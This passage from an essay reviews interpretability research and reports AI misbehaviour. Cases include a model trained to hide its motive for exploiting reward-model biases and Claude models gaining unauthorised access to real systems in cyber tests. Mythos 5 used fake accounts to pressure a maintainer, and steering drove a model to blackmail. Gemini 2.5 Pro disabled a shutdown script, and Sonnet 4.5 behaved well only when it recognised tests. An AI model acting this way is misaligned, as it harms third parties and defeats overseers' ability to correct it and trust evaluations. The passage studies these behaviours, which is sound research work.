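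The verbaliser also helped with the mathematics problems where Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 after calculating 24. The researchers had suspected the model had memorised wrong answers, and again they traced the behaviour to training data.

### Looking for a hidden motive

A reply in the wrong language is easy to notice, but it is harder to discover that many small oddities share a cause the model has learned to conceal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internal states help find such causes, using the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits supposed biases in reward models. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. They then trained it to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why.

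An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a verbaliser and in under 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

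This is a large improvement from a very low base. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 75% at a 13% success rate, compared with 26% at 3%. But somebody would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

The set-up also favoured the verbaliser. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalisers trained at a later layer named individual biases but not the motive, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had learned about the invented study too. It could have detected a chocolate recipe in an activation and supplied the rest from what it had learned in training. An auditor would still get the right answer, but it would be weaker evidence of what produced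 that particular recipe.

Searching the training data sometimes worked better than using the verbaliser. When the agent could search only data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately, and the verbaliser was close to a distraction. When the agent could also search data from later stages, it did worse because it assumed the fault came from there and spent most of its effort on the wrong files. Adding the verbaliser helped in that case.

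### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic also had to explain why its models had attacked real computers. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A separate incident occurred in a test where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

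Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a text search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This process found Anthropic's four known incidents again and no others as serious. A verbaliser could not have searched this many transcripts, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of even a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

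Internal evidence becomes more useful once investigators have found an incident and want to explain it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable work into such investigations for that reason.

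Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can confirm a misconfigured network from its settings, but motivated reasoning is harder to confirm because it concerns why the model reached a conclusion. A model that mistakes real computers for simulated ones needs a different repair from one that has worked out that they are real and finds an excuse to continue, yet both might write that they are in a simulation. Reading their activations could help engineers tell them apart, though this would need the kind of intervention that was missing in the "No_macro_used" case.

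### Trying to correct missed emergencies

An engineer who finds information inside a model may still be unable to use it to correct the model's answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, the sorting of urgent cases from routine ones. They used 400 short case descriptions, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. Before any intervention, a general model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught 65 of the 144 hazards. Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck containing 33,732 medical concepts, caught 51.

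The researchers tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. On Steerling, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. On Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. They also used activation patching, and a method called truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering. In this study the last two were nearly the same operation, applied at neighbouring layers:

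h ← h + αd, where d = (h̄_caught − h̄_missed) / ‖h̄_caught − h̄_missed‖

Here h̄_caught and h̄_missed are the average activations for hazards the model caught and missed, and α is the strength of the push.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
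| Hazard features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Patching, α = 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Patching, α = 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| TSV steering, α = 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| TSV steering, α = 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling rows cover only the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study. Oddly, the best result came from switching off the hazard concepts, and switching off random concepts did no worse. With random concepts off, the model caught 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught, so its new answers had little to do with its old ones. Basu and colleagues found that almost all the concept values were close to zero, which suggests that the model mostly doesn't use these concepts to produce its answers.

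TSV steering did best. At α = 5 it had a net gain of 10, while a random direction of the same strength had a net loss of 6, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could make this comparison at α = 10. They also calculated the direction from the same cases they tried to correct, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The table covers only hazards. Steering that made Qwen call every case urgent would score very well, so a hospital would also need to know how many of the 256 benign cases became false alarms.

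Basu and colleagues contrast these results with a probe on Qwen's activations, which ranked a hazard above a benign case 98.2% of the time. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on, with a gap of 53 percentage points between what it knows and what it does. But they get that gap by subtracting the share of hazards caught from the probe's ranking score, and the two measure different things. The probe's task may also have been easier than it appears, because most of the hazards (132 of 144) came from the physician-written cases, while most of the benign cases (188 of 256) were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which set a case came from would score about 83% on the same ranking measure.

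The software that judged Qwen's answers also counted some correct ones as errors. It looked for certain phrases and missed some recommendations of urgent action because of how Qwen had worded them. With better software, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had in fact caught about 40 of the 79 hazards it was recorded as missing. Some of the 19 apparent corrections may therefore be only changes of wording in answers that were already right, even if, as Basu and colleagues argue, the scoring problem affects the original and altered models equally.

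The autoencoder result is also hard to interpret because the researchers trained the autoencoder on very little data, about 63,000 activations from the same 400 cases. Raising random features also changed nothing, and they suggest that later layers compensated. The intervention may also have been too weak, since 20 features are few compared with the roughly 1,455 active for each token.

So the study is decent evidence that changing an internal state can be a poor way to fix errors, even when engineers can read that state. It is weaker evidence that steering is fundamentally limited. The paper proposes changing several layers at once, retraining the model, or leaving the answers alone and using the probe to flag likely mistakes for a person to review.

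### Where to make the change

The place where a model holds information need not be the best place to change it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this on facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used a form of activation patching to locate each fact, then edited the weights at different layers to replace it with a false one. The locations found by patching were almost no help in predicting where editing would work best. The layer they edited was a much better predictor of success.

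In the loan model, for example, the postcode enters at the first step, but an engineer can halve its influence just as well at the second, by changing the 2 in y = 2a to 1. In a transformer, a later layer can similarly override what an earlier one contributed.

A feature that seems to represent the right thing may still have no effect on the answer. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, part of the May *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features about green were active on the same word in the question. Similar texts activated them, and they promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature fed into others related to the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green,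 suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one in each group able to change a particular answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. The score was

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promoted gave 0.446. Adding information about the later features it connected to brought the score down to 0.355. Connections therefore help to choose what to change, but with ten groups and a score still far from zero, an engineer would have to try the candidates anyway.

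The same method picked out one "desperation" feature from several that looked alike. Strengthening it made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a safety test. None of the other features had this effect when strengthened, and their connections suggest that they relate to talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

### Confirming that a repair worked

An ordinary test is enough to confirm a repair for many faults, but it becomes unreliable when the model can recognise it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes such a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose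 to about 8%.

An engineer who had relied on the 0% would have concluded that the problem was solved. The 8% should be interpreted carefully too, because subtracting a random direction of the same size might also have caused some bad behaviour. Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about why his team had changed its approach, with this case.

The same uncertainty remains after the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because a model that recognises them will keep passing.

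### When cheaper methods are enough

Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated another alarming behaviour without looking at activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down". The researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

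Rewriting a prompt takes almost no effort, and here it both tested the suspected cause and fixed the fault. It is slightly weaker as a diagnosis, because a clear order could also override some other motive for avoiding shutdown. Full compliance therefore doesn't prove that confusion was the only cause. This may not matter to someone who only needs the model to shut down, but it does matter for predicting what the model will do under a vaguer prompt.

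The methods that take fewer resources have different limits. Rewording a prompt tests only causes that somebody has thought of. Searching the training data requires access to it and some idea of what to search for. A behavioural test can miss faults if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Internal tools take more resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training a verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. That much computing is easier to justify once a day of rewording prompts has failed.

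### Why two leading teams changed course

This comparison with simpler methods is a large part of why Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders also failed to beat simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests.

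The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and turns it into a task it can measure on current models. It tries prompting, steering and probes before more complex methods. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to see within about two weeks whether a direction is working. The team kept a more limited role for autoencoders, which it considers good at finding things nobody was looking for. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

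Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but mostly attributes the change to a growing need for results now. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. They have also caused real incidents that need explaining. The team now concentrates on work likely to help within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned thinking that models don't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

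The two teams still work differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's group tends to pick a puzzling behaviour and explore it freely, using measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team admires the results but thinks most researchers would get lost without firmer limits.

### What defenders of the fuller aim reply

One researcher commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and would have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it. The team argues only that researchers already do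 more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead to how the pragmatic approach evaluates methods. Interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods that avoid their extra overhead. The methods that survive are therefore those that do well on the task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay cites verbalisers as an example, because nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

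That objection seems a little too strong for the language-switching case, where a description of this kind led researchers to data they could check. But it has some force for faults that have not yet appeared, because a team that measures itself on known faults can't measure its progress on those. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field originally aimed, among other things, to anticipate problems before anyone met them in use, even in models not yet built. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, that broader aim may also be easier to achieve than it looked in 2025.

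The hidden-motive benchmark partly answers the objection, because the agents don't know what they are looking for. But its designers did know, and they used that knowledge to choose the layer.
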